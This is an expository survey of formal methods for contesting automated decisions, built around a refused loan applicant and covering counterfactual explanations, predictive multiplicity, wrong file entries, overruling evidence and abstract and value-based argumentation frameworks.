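# Formal methods for objecting to and contesting the behaviour of AI systems

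## Contesting a decision, explaining it and adapting to it

An AI system is contestable if people can challenge what it decides about them, and if this leads someone to assess the challenge and act on it. A contestation is an affected party's claim, with grounds, that a decision or action is wrong, made so that somebody will review it and perhaps change it. An affected party is anyone the decision affects, whether or not they use the system. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is accountable for its decisions. Many codes of AI ethics call for contestability, and European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Yet Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found no guidance in the ethics codes on what the process should look like.

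Formal methods are meant to fill that gap with logic, mathematics and algorithms. They define what counts as an objection, put it in a form that a computer can process, decide by a stated rule whether it succeeds, and work out what should change. Henin and Le Métayer published a formal framework in 2021, so Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) overstated things a little when they wrote in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that explainable AI, the research into making automated decisions intelligible, had no formal definition of contestability and no algorithm that guaranteed it. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge the 2021 framework hard to put into practice, because an operator would have to write out all its decision norms in logic and rank the strength of the arguments.

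### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan and the bank's system refuses her because her file lists her income as unstable. The entry is out of date because her contract became permanent in March. She also hasn't missed a payment in five years. She wants the bank to reverse the refusal.

She needs a ground, meaning the reason or evidence for her objection, and she has two. Her employment contract shows that the bank has a fact wrong. Her payment history shows that the bank has ignored, or given too little weight to, a fact that it may have recorded correctly. A formal method has to keep the two grounds separate because they succeed or fail in different ways.

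A person or program must then turn the letter into a representation that the bank's system can process. The contract fits easily into a database field, but there may be no field for the payment history if the model never took it as an input. An online form that accepted only corrections would then lose half of her case. The bank needs another way to record the objection, for instance as an argument against the argument "her income is unstable, so she is a bad risk". Computational argumentation, which represents disputes as arguments that attack or support one another, provides many of the methods used in this area.

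To test the objection about the contract, the bank can correct the field and run the model again. If the output changes to approval, her challenge succeeds. If it does not, she was right about the contract but still does not get the loan. A rerun cannot test the payment history if the model does not read it, so the bank has to consult a norm or weigh one consideration against another. How much proof she needs also depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a triggering standard, which evidence meets when it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, from an overturn standard, which it meets when it is enough to reverse the decision. A copy of the contract meets the triggering standard, but whether it meets the overturn standard depends on the rerun.

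If she succeeds, the narrowest remedy is to approve this one loan, which is local contestation. But if the entry was wrong because the bank refreshes its employment data only once a year, the next applicant with a new contract will be refused too. Only a global contestation, which corrects the shared rule or model, would help them.

### Explanation, justification and recourse

The bank could answer her letter at length without addressing her objection, for example by explaining how it reached the decision. A common form of explanation is the counterfactual, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. An algorithm produces one by searching for the smallest change to her data, by some measure, that would reverse the decision. Hers might read, "Had your income been stable, the bank would have approved the loan." She would then know which entry to check, but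 she would have to know for herself that it is false.

To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that it is acceptable under stated norms. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between explanation and justification with another loan, where the bank explains that its decision took the applicant's age into account. This may help the applicant understand the refusal, but it is not a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The bank would also have to state its policy, for example that borrowers must be of legal age and must finish repaying before they retire, and show that the decision follows it. In the case of the woman with the permanent contract, the policy might be that the bank lends only to people with stable incomes. She can accept that policy and still contest the refusal, because the justification relies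 on the false premise that she lacks a stable income.

Huang and Grote use "justification" in a broader sense, for whether an operator may defensibly use a model at all, given the whole population subject to its decisions. Developers and operators have to show this. Contestation concerns a decision about one person, who has to detect the error. Dignum and colleagues put more of the burden on the operator even in individual cases, since an appeal obliges the operator's representatives to show that the decision meets the agreed requirements. A formal method must assign this burden because it needs a rule for what happens when one side has nothing more to say. If the applicant bears the burden and says nothing, the refusal stands, whereas if the bank bears it and doesn't answer her objection, she wins.

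Recourse is advice on what a rejected loan applicant could change about herself to get a different decision next time. Lyons and colleagues describe a toolkit by Ustun and colleagues that computes a "flipset", a list of changes within a person's power that would flip the model's output. They also report Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's criticism that this approach assumes the original decision was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast recourse with contestation by separating the decision from the fact it should track, here whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and tries to change both, so that she becomes someone who will repay and the bank lends to her. If she contests the decision instead, she holds that she would have repaid all along and that only the decision needs to change.

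Huang and Grote add that recourse is about a future decision and contestation about a past one. They describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial, and note that an operator that fears liability or a loss of trust may have reason to hide its error. They also argue that recourse and complaints of discrimination call for different counterfactuals, since those for recourse vary features a person can change, while discrimination typically involves features she cannot change, such as race or age.

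The distinction is less clear in the loan case. The counterfactual about stable income is useful advice if the entry is true, but points to the error if the entry is false, and the applicant can't tell which from the counterfactual alone. A bank that offered only recourse would tell her to get a permanent contract and apply again, even though she already has one.

### What people contest, and who does it

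Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, sort the earlier literature by what people contest, who contests it and by what method. The things contested include a system's design, its training data and training procedure, its inputs, its outputs and the system as a whole. The contesters are always human: the people whom the decisions concern, their representatives, groups bringing something like a class action, professionals, subject experts and regulators. Some methods are organisational, such as third-party oversight or participatory design, in which stakeholders help develop the system. Others are technical and rely on operation logs or on explanations of the model. The loan applicant is about the simplest case in this classification, a layperson with a document who contests a decision about herself.

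Their own proposal treats the system as a model M that maps each input x to an output y = M(x). In setting A, someone objects to the output y for a particular x. In setting B, the objection is to how M gets from x to y. In setting C, it is to M in general. They illustrate this with a lender whose model consists of three rules:

- emp(X) ∧ ¬breaks(X) → continuous_emp(X)
- continuous_emp(X) → loan(X)
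- ¬continuous_emp(X) → ¬loan(X)

A person who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only the continuously employed get a loan. Suppose an applicant has a job but once took parental leave. The model cannot derive that she is continuously employed, so it refuses her the loan. This step relies on the convention, common in logic programming, that whatever the rules cannot prove counts as false. Under setting A, she objects to the refusal. Under B, she objects to how the rules turned her leave into a lack of continuous employment. Under C, a regulator with no application of its own might object that the definition of continuous employment is biased.

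Besides M, contestation on this account requires that the system have methods of explanation and redress, that the contester have grounds, and that both sides have a way to interact, whether in ordinary conversation or in a formal protocol. In the example, redress might mean adding an exception for breaks taken for training or parental leave. The explanation needed depends on the objection. A person can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it, but she can object to the reasoning only if the explanation exposes it, which a list of influential features may not do. Objections to the whole model need an explanation that covers all inputs.

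None of these four requirements provides a way to judge whether an objection is good. Redress applies to issues that somebody has raised successfully, so that judgement has to be made separately. Leofante and colleagues propose computational argumentation as the framework for the whole process, including assessing the grounds. In their position paper, they say that a complete system still needs considerable engineering work.

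In a footnote they also set aside objections to inputs as trivial, because upholding one does not require changing M. The applicant's complaint about her contract is an objection of this kind. The model can indeed stay as it is, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe her document, which date's data to use in the rerun and who may amend the file. The omission is also odd because they criticise the literature on recourse for ignoring decisions based on incorrect or incomplete data.

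Dignum and colleagues restore the input as a target of appeal. In their scheme, an appeal can target the input (whether the data are accurate or relevant), the algorithm (whether it is fair, accurate, consistent and in line with policy) or the output (whether the result is adequate or correct). They assume a black box, a system that outsiders can observe only through its inputs and outputs, so their scheme has no real counterpart to setting B. The applicant's complaints can be classified as follows.

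| Her complaint | Target | Setting | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her contract has been permanent since March | Input | Set aside | Her file, and perhaps the decision after a rerun |
| The bank should not refuse someone with five years of punctual payments | Output | A | This decision |
| The model wrongly inferred an unstable income from her work history | No separate target | B | How the rule applies to her |
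| The model takes no account of payment history | Algorithm | C | The model, for every applicant |

Her payment history can support the claim that this refusal is wrong or the claim that the model is flawed, and correcting the model would require a much larger change. In the scheme of Dignum and colleagues, she may criticise the algorithm in her appeal, but appeals lead to local changes, while global changes come from third-party audits.

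### Appeal afterwards, or design from the start

In April and May 2019 the Australian government invited comment on a proposed AI ethics framework that made contestability one of its eight principles. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions and analysed the relevant passages of the 65 that used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress". Most treated contestation as a process that follows the decision, much as it does when the decision-maker is human. The organisation reviews its own decision, and then perhaps an ombudsman, tribunal or court does. The AI Now Institute was one of the few exceptions, and suggested designing due process into the systems themselves.

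This is weak evidence that the majority view is right. Lyons and colleagues do not say how large the majority was, and most submissions came from academia and the private sector, with few from the people worst affected by automated decisions. The government's paper had already described contestability as a process for challenging an algorithm's use or output, which suggests an appeal. Lyons and colleagues also wonder whether respondents simply preferred what they knew.

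They describe Australia's automated "robo-debt" system, which for four years matched welfare payments against tax returns, raised debts and pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. The government conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Many recipients had never contested their debts.

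The rival view treats contestability as something developers build into a system, which Almada (2019) calls "contestability by design" in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) recounts his argument that developers make significant decisions throughout a system's life, including choices about data and about how a model represents people, so those affected should be able to dispute these choices before the system judges anyone. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his more modest minimum, that users and third parties must be able to effectively seek human intervention in a given decision.

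Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, a definition still current in the work of Yurrita and colleagues (2025). From a systematic review of the literature they extracted five features that a system should have:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over its decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review and intervention
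- tools with which outsiders can scrutinise it

They add six practices to these: safeguards before development starts, "agonistic" development (an open dispute with stakeholders about how to model them), quality assurance during development, quality assurance after deployment, risk mitigation such as user training, and third-party oversight. Before training a model, a bank following these practices would ask borrowers whether contract type is a fair stand-in for a stable income. It might check each refusal with a second, independent system and send disagreements to a human. It would also treat the applicant's successful appeal as a sign that other files may be out of date. The framework collects other people's recommendations, and Alfrink and colleagues offer it as a starting point for testing in particular settings.

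Huang and Grote think this definition is too broad because it includes much of what they call justification. Evidence that a model is fit for a population may not help one person overturn a refusal. This objection matters for formal definitions because a procedure can settle whether a bank wrongly refused a particular applicant, whereas openness to intervention over a system's whole life depends partly on the organisation and comes in degrees.

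On the appeal view, a formal method has a bounded task. It deals with one decision, already made on a known date, and must supply a language for stating the ground of the objection, a test that ends in a verdict and a remedy for that case. A reviewer can reproduce the decision only if the operator has logged the inputs, the state of the model and the rules in force at the time. The design view also requires the operator to state its norms beforehand, precisely enough for someone to check decisions against them, and the method must handle objections from groups and feed the successful ones back into the model. Alfrink and colleagues, following Henin and Le Métayer, hold that formal logic cannot describe systems built by machine learning, whose performance is better assessed by statistics. This looks too strong as a general claim, since Leofante and colleagues point to work on the formal verification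 of AI models. For a lender, though, defining a creditworthy person in logic may be harder than describing the model.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, raises a difficulty for formal methods on either view. He argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to generic opposition to the outcome. As Alfrink and colleagues report his position, contesting means exchanging arguments about the substance of the decision, which no fully automated process can do, because computation can show how a decision came about but not why it is right. Leofante and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and envisage machines that assess grounds, revise their own decisions and even contest one another. If Sarra is right, software could still record the applicant's grounds, rerun the model with the corrected entry and show a reviewer which conclusions follow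 from which premises, but a person at the bank would have to answer the applicant.

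## The evidence that shows a decision is wrong

Whoever answers the applicant, person or machine, needs a standard for judging whether the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues take that standard from the operator's own aim. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the applicant has to show that it should have approved her given that aim. She doesn't have to persuade the bank to change it.

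### Three versions of the decision

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision, d*, equals y, which means approving applicants who would repay and refusing the rest. "Normative" here refers to the operator's own principle, whether or not it is morally justified.

Nobody can observe y on the day she applies, so the bank must use probabilities. Let x be her true features, such as her income and type of contract, and p(x) the probability that a person with those features repays. The bank chooses a threshold τ, which sets how much risk of error it accepts. The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is to approve her if p(x) > τ and refuse her otherwise. But the bank doesn't know p and may be wrong about x. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the values in its file, x̃, so its actual decision, d̂(x̃), is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

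Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and 85 per cent of people with her true features repay. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her. If the model uses the outdated entry and estimates 0.55, the actual decision is to refuse her. If she would have lost her job next year and defaulted, the refusal is normatively correct by luck, but still epistemically incorrect.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d* and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker notions, which concern the points within a small distance ε of her recorded features. The decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly at at least one of these points. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is wrong at at least one of them.

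| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence they match to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly at some point near hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
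| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong at some point near hers | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

The paper's appendix proves that epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which in turn implies somewhere inaccuracy, provided the file is accurate. Normative contestability is not part of this chain, because a decision can be epistemically wrong without being normatively wrong, as the job loss example shows. It ranks highest because it gives the strongest reason for reversing a decision. Somewhere inaccuracy gives almost no reason for reversal, since most models are inaccurate somewhere.

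### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations partly to help people contest decisions. Selbst and Barocas later argued that explanations can do this only when combined with human intuitions. For example, an applicant may suspect a mistake if an explanation shows that a bank's model favours people who ask for larger loans. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a conflict between a model's behaviour and a sound intuition proves.

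The relevant intuition for counterfactuals is continuity, the idea that two people with very similar features should get the same decision. It has exceptions, since a lender may approve an applicant aged 18 and refuse an otherwise identical one aged 17. Where continuity holds, a counterfactual very close to the applicant reveals an error, because the model made different decisions about two people who should have received the same one (Theorem 1). The theorem does not establish which of the two decisions was wrong.

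A counterexample from their appendix, with one number changed, illustrates this. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls. A person at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while her near neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. She can rightly complain that the model should treat them alike, but both will probably default. The model's mistake was to approve the neighbour, so correcting it would leave them both without a loan.

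LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) samples points around a person, collects the model's output at each, and fits a linear model to the results. The weight on each feature indicates whether that feature pushes the output up or down near that person. The sign of a weight can contradict a monotonicity intuition, such as the expectation that more income, all else equal, should not lower the probability of repayment. Under Theorem 2, a weight with the wrong sign proves that the model is inaccurate somewhere nearby, provided that the linear model's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's own term. Otherwise, the wrong sign might come from a poor fit. Even when the condition holds, the decision may still be right. In the example above, LIME would give a weight of −2 for a person at x = 0.6, where the true relationship rises. The model's estimates there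 are wrong, but it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that person.

An Anchor is a set of conditions on the features under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for nearby points. Its precision, 1 − δ, is the share of those points that get the same decision. The corresponding intuition is that certain features are a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose one such reason calls for approval, but the Anchor leads to refusal. If a nearby point meets both sets of conditions with probability greater than δ, then by Theorem 3 the model decides wrongly somewhere nearby.

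This third result looks too modest. The theorem concerns a person to whom the reason applies, but the person in the accompanying counterexample doesn't meet the reason's conditions. If the applicant does meet them, and they are sufficient for approval, then refusing her is epistemically wrong and she doesn't need an argument about her neighbours. She would find it hard to establish that a reason is sufficient. Many people would accept a very high salary as a sufficient reason, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, but heavy debts or an unstable job history can outweigh it.

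They illustrate these clashes with the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 applicants as good or bad risks. They trained a decision tree with no depth limit and found the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. That applicant would have been approved if they had requested 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant. For Anchors, they used a tree only three levels deep, which refused all 83 training applicants who had a poor entry for their current account and a loan longer than 31.5 months. They compared this with an opposing rule that applicants with long loans and good savings should be accepted. Ten people met the conditions of both rules.

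The examples prove that such clashes can occur, but not how often they occur in a competent lender's model. The deep tree got 68 per cent of its test cases right, slightly worse than approving everybody would have done, since 70 per cent of the applicants are good risks.

In cases of discrimination, a single counterfactual may be enough to show that a decision is wrong. Huang and Grote consider a job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. He need not show that the model misjudged his ability, because the employer had no right to let race decide. The negative result of Freiesleben and colleagues therefore applies to complaints that a model predicted wrongly, but not to this complaint about discrimination. The right counterfactual can still be difficult to find. A model might reject him if only his race or only his sex were different, but accept him if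 both were, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features.

### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves choices that neither the data nor the bank's expertise can settle, including the random seed. Different choices produce different models, many of which perform about equally well but make different predictions about particular people. Researchers call these differences predictive multiplicity and the set of similarly performing models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about incompatible accounts of one crime.

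Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 37 approve the applicant while 63 refuse her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 63 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 37 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from the hundred is wrong about her with probability at least 0.37. This is Theorem 4 of Freiesleben and colleagues, and the two cases are the whole proof:

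P(the model is wrong about her) ≥ min{P(it approves her), P(it refuses her)}

The theorem assumes that her file is accurate. Its probabilities are over all the models the training process could have produced, of which the hundred are a sample. The figure of 0.37 is therefore an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.05, and such estimates are slightly too low on average.

The 37 per cent figure describes the process before the bank draws a model. It is not the probability that her refusal was wrong, because the bank has already drawn a model and that model refused her. If refusal was correct, the 37 per cent was the risk of wrongly approving her, which did not happen. To calculate the probability that this refusal is wrong, one would also need to know how likely it was beforehand that she deserved approval. The bound also can't exceed one half, because it is the smaller of two shares.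 Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the grounds that can warrant reversal. It seems better suited to what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard, which is enough to start a review, unless the bank also accepts a rule that no refusal may depend on a random seed.

If all the models agree, the bound is zero, but they may all be wrong. They learn from the same kind of data and the same features, so they can share a bias. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, from whether the prediction is correct.

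Prison data from Catalonia suggest that this matters in practice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime. When tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 models agreed about nearly 70 per cent of them, even though the models weighted the features quite differently. Disagreement was concentrated near the decision threshold. The models also made largely the same mistakes, and Theorem 4 would not help a person whom all of them misjudged. Some of these shared mistakes may be due to unpredictability, since Singh and Castillo measured errors against what people went on to do, while the theorem is about errors relative to the true probability.

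Models disagree more on other data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and found a competing model of nearly the same accuracy that reversed the prediction for 17 per cent of people. In the data on violent reoffending, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans received conflicting predictions from such models, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people. Singh and Castillo think their own models may have agreed more because those models had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation.

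The result also depends on how the operator builds the set of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling whoever uses a system the "conflict ratio" for each person, which has the same form as the estimate in Theorem 4. In the paper's simulation, half the cases were coin flips by construction, so an ideal set of models would split evenly on them. When 10,000 models were trained on one fixed sample, their predictions were too similar, and much of this conflict did not show. A set of just 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came much closer to the true amount of conflict.

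This is a problem for Freiesleben and colleagues' definition of a Rashomon set, which keeps the dataset fixed. A bank that followed it exactly could report less disagreement than there is. However, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, and a bank could fairly reply that such models are not equally good.

Singh and Castillo would act on the disagreement between the models without waiting for anyone to object. Their policy, which they describe as a built-in appeal, gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with models they had trained for accuracy alone, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43 to about 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 per cent. A bank following the same policy would approve any applicant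 whom at least one good model approves, and would bear the cost of the extra defaults.

An operator could also make the models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections that trade some accuracy for less disagreement. The corrections would make decisions less arbitrary, but an applicant would lose evidence she might have used, and any error the models shared could remain.

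### Wrong values in the file

The applicant's complaint about her contract is simpler. She says her true features are x, not x̃. If she can prove this, and the model decides differently for x, then the bank's refusal is epistemically contestable under Theorem 5. The theorem assumes that the model's decisions are epistemically correct. This is a strong assumption, but a bank that denied it to resist her appeal would be arguing against its own model. The proof requires only that the model is right about people with her corrected features.

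To use this ground, she must find out what the bank has recorded and what the model would do with other values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which lets a person submit a limited set of alternative inputs of her choice and see the model's estimate for each. The applicant could change only "temporary contract" to "permanent contract". If the estimate rose from 0.55 to 0.78 against a threshold of 0.7, she would know that the wrong entry decided her case. If it rose only to 0.65, correcting that entry alone would not change the decision, though she might find a second wrong entry whose correction would make up the difference.

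If the bank gave her a counterfactual instead, she might never learn of the error. The counterfactual about stable income would point her to the incorrect entry, but many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and nothing ensures that the bank will offer that one. Huang and Grote think it is easier and better to show people their files and ask whether the entries are right.

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to query the model repeatedly, for complaints about more than wrong data. The person chooses the questions, so the operator can't select only the explanations that suit it. But the number of queries has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People therefore have to choose their queries carefully, perhaps by testing the most plausible suspicion first or by covering different kinds of feature. Many won't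 know which facts about themselves are relevant, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help them. Contestation would then cost considerably more than sending out an automatic explanation.

### Evidence that the model never used

What-if access can't help with the payment history if the model has no input for it. Here the applicant can grant that the bank's decision was correct given the features it looked at, but she claims that it stops being correct once the bank looks at more. If the model uses features X, additional features E are overruling evidence when the epistemically correct decision given X and E together differs from the one given X alone.

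Freiesleben and colleagues base this ground on Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. A professor would take these into account, but a fixed model can't. Huang and Grote give a similar example, although they present it as a failure of the model to generalise. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason for the prediction doesn't apply to him. He has to know a fair amount of medicine to make that argument.

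Freiesleben and colleagues regard overruling evidence as the closest a person can usually get to normative contestability, because nobody can observe in advance whether a loan will be repaid. Such evidence isn't always available. For example, someone who would repay only because of a future lottery win has none to offer now.

They support the ground with Theorem 6. According to the theorem, if a decision-maker knows the true probabilities both for X alone and for X with E, using E as well never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This is false in general. For example, suppose a bank has an approval threshold of 0.7, and each person in a group has a probability of 0.8 of repaying, given X. The bank approves them all and is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If E divides the group into equal halves with probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0, the bank refuses the first half, of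 whom 60 per cent would have repaid, and approves the second half without error. It is then wrong in 30 per cent of cases across the whole group.

| | Decision | Expected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, probability 0.8 | Approve | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| With E, half at 0.6 | Refuse | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| With E, half at 1.0 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| With E, average | | 0.3 | 0.09 |

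The proof in the appendix goes wrong in its first step, which assumes that no rule can make fewer errors than applying the bank's threshold to the true probabilities. That holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5, where each person gets the decision that matches the more likely outcome. A bank with a threshold of 0.7 turns away people who are more likely than not to repay. It accepts more errors overall because it considers a default worse than a lost customer.

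Weighting the errors by their cost to the bank repairs the theorem. Let a wrong approval cost 0.7 and a wrong refusal 0.3. Approving someone then has an expected cost of 0.7 × (1 − p) and refusing her 0.3 × p, so approval is cheaper exactly when p is above 0.7, which is the bank's threshold. By this measure, E lowers the expected cost from 0.14 to 0.09, as the last column shows. The same holds for any threshold τ with costs of τ and 1 − τ. A decision-maker who sees E can still ignore it, so choosing the cheaper decision can't do worse on average than deciding without E. This version also fits better with the results that Freiesleben and colleagues cite for the principle of total evidence, which concern expected utility when information costs almost nothing.

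However, the theorem doesn't directly describe an actual appeal. It averages over everyone and assumes that the bank sees E whether it helps or hurts the applicant, as in the case of the people whose probability drops to 0.6. Applicants who appeal will mostly send evidence in their own favour, and the bank has to allow for that. The bank also rarely has an estimate of the probability given both X and E, so the applicant must argue that five years of punctual payments raise her probability from 0.55 to above 0.7, and someone at the bank must judge whether they do. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think operators have most reason to listen to an applicant when the model predicts poorly in general or its prediction for that person is very uncertain.

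### What the framework leaves out

The applicant may think a threshold of 0.7 is too harsh, or object to lending by predicted repayment at all. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside because they judge every decision by principles the operator already holds. They acknowledge that this becomes a problem when the data reflect discrimination. If a group has repaid less often because lenders gave it worse terms, a model can estimate its members' probabilities of repayment perfectly, and the bank's refusals will count as epistemically correct. Removing the protected attribute often doesn't help, because other features can stand in for it. Someone contesting such a decision needs an ethical argument and can't rely on any of the six theorems.

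They also assume that the operator wants to make the right decision. A bank that would profit from approving a reliable borrower has reason to welcome her evidence, but they concede that in many real settings the two sides' interests conflict, and they leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. They expect operators to complain that training extra models and answering every submission is costly, and that giving people access to a model may reveal trade secrets. They reply that an operator that can't support contestation perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. In the loan case, the applicant has only her contract and payment record, while the bank has the file, the model and the means to train a hundred others.

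## Arguments, attacks and which claims survive

Evidence does not end a dispute if the other side can answer it. Suppose the applicant sends the bank her contract, and the bank replies that she is still in her probation period, during which her employer could easily dismiss her. She writes back that her probation has ended. Somebody then has to work out whether the refusal still stands.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) shows how to work out which arguments survive attack in any set of arguments. Dung wanted an exact account of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

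### Computing what survives

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a relation that records which argument attacks which. Dung's frameworks are abstract, meaning that they ignore the content of the arguments and keep only the attacks. The loan dispute has four arguments:

- R: her income is unstable, so the bank should refuse her
- C: her contract is permanent
- P: the contract is in its probation period
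- E: the probation period has ended

C attacks R, P attacks C, and E attacks P.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members. For example, {R, P} is conflict-free but not admissible, because E attacks P and neither R nor P attacks E. {C, E} is admissible, because E attacks P, which is the only attacker of C.

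A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The grounded extension is more cautious, and one builds it in steps. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set, which defends only the arguments that nothing attacks, and apply F until the result stops changing:

- F(∅) = {E}
- F({E}) = {E, C}
- F({E, C}) = {E, C}

The grounded extension is therefore {E, C}, which is also the only preferred extension. R is missing because C attacks it and neither E nor C attacks C. Repeating the calculation after each letter gives a different verdict every time.

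| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | The argument for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| R | {R} | Survives |
| R, C | {C} | Fails |
| R, C, P | {P, R} | Survives |
| R, C, P, E | {E, C} | Fails |

When R fails, the bank loses its reason for refusing the applicant, but she has not yet given it a reason to approve her. Whether she gets the loan depends on a rule outside the framework. She gets it if the bank approves everyone who has no surviving argument against them, but she needs another argument if the bank approves only people with a surviving argument in their favour.

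### Ties and who breaks them

She might use her payment history for this, arguing that the bank should approve her because she has not missed a payment in five years. Suppose the bank answers that it should refuse her because the repayments would take up too much of her salary. The two arguments attack each other because they recommend opposite decisions. The grounded extension is now empty, since each argument has an attacker and the empty set defends neither. There are two preferred extensions, one containing her argument and the other containing the bank's. Dung's example of such a tie is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

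*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) breaks ties according to the value each argument promotes. Its frameworks add a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. One then deletes the failed attacks and computes the extensions as before. If her argument promotes fairness and the bank's promotes caution, she wins if the audience ranks fairness higher and loses if it ranks caution higher.

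Some arguments survive under every ranking of values, and Bench-Capon calls these objectively acceptable. His main example is about Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. The first argument, based on the value of life, is that Hal was justified because he was saving his life. The second, based on property, attacks the first on the grounds that he infringed Carla's rights. The third, also based on property, attacks the second on the grounds that he did not infringe them if he compensates her. Hal's justification survives under both rankings. If life ranks higher, the attack on it fails. If property ranks higher, the attack would succeed, but the argument about compensation defeats the attacking argument.

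The method can give odd results when it deletes attacks. Suppose someone adds that Hal need not pay, since nobody should die for being poor. This argument promotes life and attacks the one about compensation. An audience that puts life first now accepts both that Hal was justified and that he wrongly infringed Carla's rights, because the method has deleted the attack between these two arguments. Other systems reverse such an attack, so that the stronger argument attacks the weaker one. Here, the argument from saving a life would defeat the one from property rights. *ABA+* describes a system of the same name that reverses attacks in this way between arguments built from assumptions.

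Values cannot override facts in Bench-Capon's scheme, because every audience must rank fact highest. The bank could not dismiss her contract by saying it values caution more. But if the two sides disagree about a fact, such as whether her probation has ended, no ranking of values can settle it, and someone has to check.

Bench-Capon was thinking of judges, who prefer one argument to another according to the values the legislature wants to protect and must explain the preference to the parties. At a bank, the operator would probably write the ranking itself, before the applicant objects, even though it is a party to the dispute. If it put caution first, it would win every tie of this kind. Objective acceptability gives the applicant some protection, because an objectively acceptable argument wins under every ranking, no matter who chose the ranking. But objective acceptability does not protect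 an argument in a two-way attack with an argument for another value, as her argument from payment history is here. She would need to be able to see and contest the ranking, or a regulator would have to set it.

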